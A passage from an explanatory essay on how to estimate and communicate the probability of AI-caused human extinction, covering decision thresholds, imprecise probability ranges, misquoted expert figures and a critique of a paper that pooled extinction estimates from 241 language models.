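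The probability also has to assume that the measure isn't taken. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that everyone expects governments to deflect. The forecast risk of impact is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. Similarly, if forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% because they expect strict regulation, their forecast doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary.

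The 0.1% case is also less secure than it appears in the table. The three direct estimates of extinction range from 0.09% to 17%, so the lower end is just below 0.1%. If the estimates from all the venues are more than 4.5 times too high, the lower end of the 0.45–20% range also drops below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor think even the superforecasters' numbers may be vast overestimates, so they have no reason to accept either range.

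A larger L lowers the threshold. Counting everyone who might ever live can make L so large that almost any probability justifies almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. When L is that large, the estimate of p no longer affects the decision, so there is no reason to pool estimates.

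Many measures have other benefits too. If these are worth B, the threshold becomes

p > (C − B) / (f × L)

When B is at least as large as C, the measure is worthwhile even if p is zero, as long as it doesn't increase the risk. These are the policies Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt. Sarma and colleagues suggest candidates that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. Both sides could support these without agreeing on a probability. The dispute matters most for measures that are expensive, have few other benefits and might work, such as a long halt to AI development.

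### What it costs to report a range

An analyst who can't defend any single value of p can instead report a set of values, known as an imprecise probability. A decision-maker then compares the options at each value in the set. If the same option is best at every value, as with the 0.1% threshold, they choose it. If the best option varies, the set doesn't determine which one to choose.

When estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the threshold for acting, decision-makers need another rule, and sensible rules can conflict. Suppose a measure costs 15 and would prevent a loss of 100, so it is worth buying if the probability of that loss is above 15%. If estimates of the probability range from 0.45% to 20%, the expected loss without the measure is between 0.45 and 20. Someone who wants to limit the worst expected loss should buy the measure, because 15 is less than 20. Someone who wants to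 limit their maximum regret should not, because buying wastes 14.55 if the probability is 0.45%, while not buying adds only 5 to the expected loss if it is 20%.

Refusing to act whenever the set of probabilities doesn't settle a decision can also mean passing up a certain gain. For example, a regulation might cost 5 and remove an expected loss of 100 × p, while a concession to industry might bring in 6 and restore that expected loss. With p anywhere from 0.45% to 20%, neither is clearly worthwhile by itself, so a government that considers them separately may reject both. Adopting both would leave the risk unchanged and yield a certain gain of 1.

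Officials can exploit a range too, by quoting 20% when they want to act and 0.45% when they don't. Treating a statistical interval as a set also means taking the values at its ends as seriously as those in the middle. A range is still more honest than a single number for estimates this uncertain, but the analyst should publish it with a central figure and a decision rule chosen in advance.

### Quoting one number

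A pooled number doesn't support a statement such as "the chance that AI will kill everyone is 3.2%", which most people would take for something like a weather forecast. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that when an expert gives a percentage, the public assumes that a well-understood procedure produced it, because that is how rain forecasts and surgical odds work. One of his suggestions is to present survey results as survey results, as in "The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%", which is true whatever the real risk is.

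People also lose track of what an estimate refers to as they repeat it. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as applying "within the next decade", but a few sentences later describes it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. Specialists make such mistakes too. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard, it described Dario Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. He had said only that things might go "really, really badly", and had given no date.

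*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. A pooled figure needs a few more details because the analyst has also chosen sources and a method. The table lists these details and gives them for the 10% in the title of Kauk's paper.

| Item | What to report | The language models' 10% |
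|---|---|---|
| Event | what has to happen, and under what assumptions | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by AI; no other assumptions |
| Horizon | the date by which it has to happen | none |
| Venues | who answered, when and how | 241 models from 33 developers, through one online service on 6 November 2026 |
| Exclusions | sources left out, and why | 95 of 344 models, mostly specialised ones, and 8 with missing answers or data |
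| Conversions | changes to the original figures | none, except averaging five runs per model |
| Rule | how the analyst combined the figures | median (the mean is 10.2%) |
| Leave-one-out results | the figure without each source in turn | almost the same without any one model |
| Shared bias | errors that all the sources may have in common | probably large, because the models learned from published human estimates |

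Kauk discloses nearly all of this and warns that the answers aren't independent judgments. The title doesn't mention the missing date or the shared bias, the two details readers most need. The models agree far more closely than people do. 90% of them gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for ESPAI's respondents. Readers could easily mistake this agreement for precision, even though the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, all 241 models count as only about two independent sources.

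A more accurate title would be "Language models trained on human estimates give a median 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, with no date". Adding that 10% to the working set as a sixth source would raise the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 3.9%, mostly because it would count the published human estimates twice.
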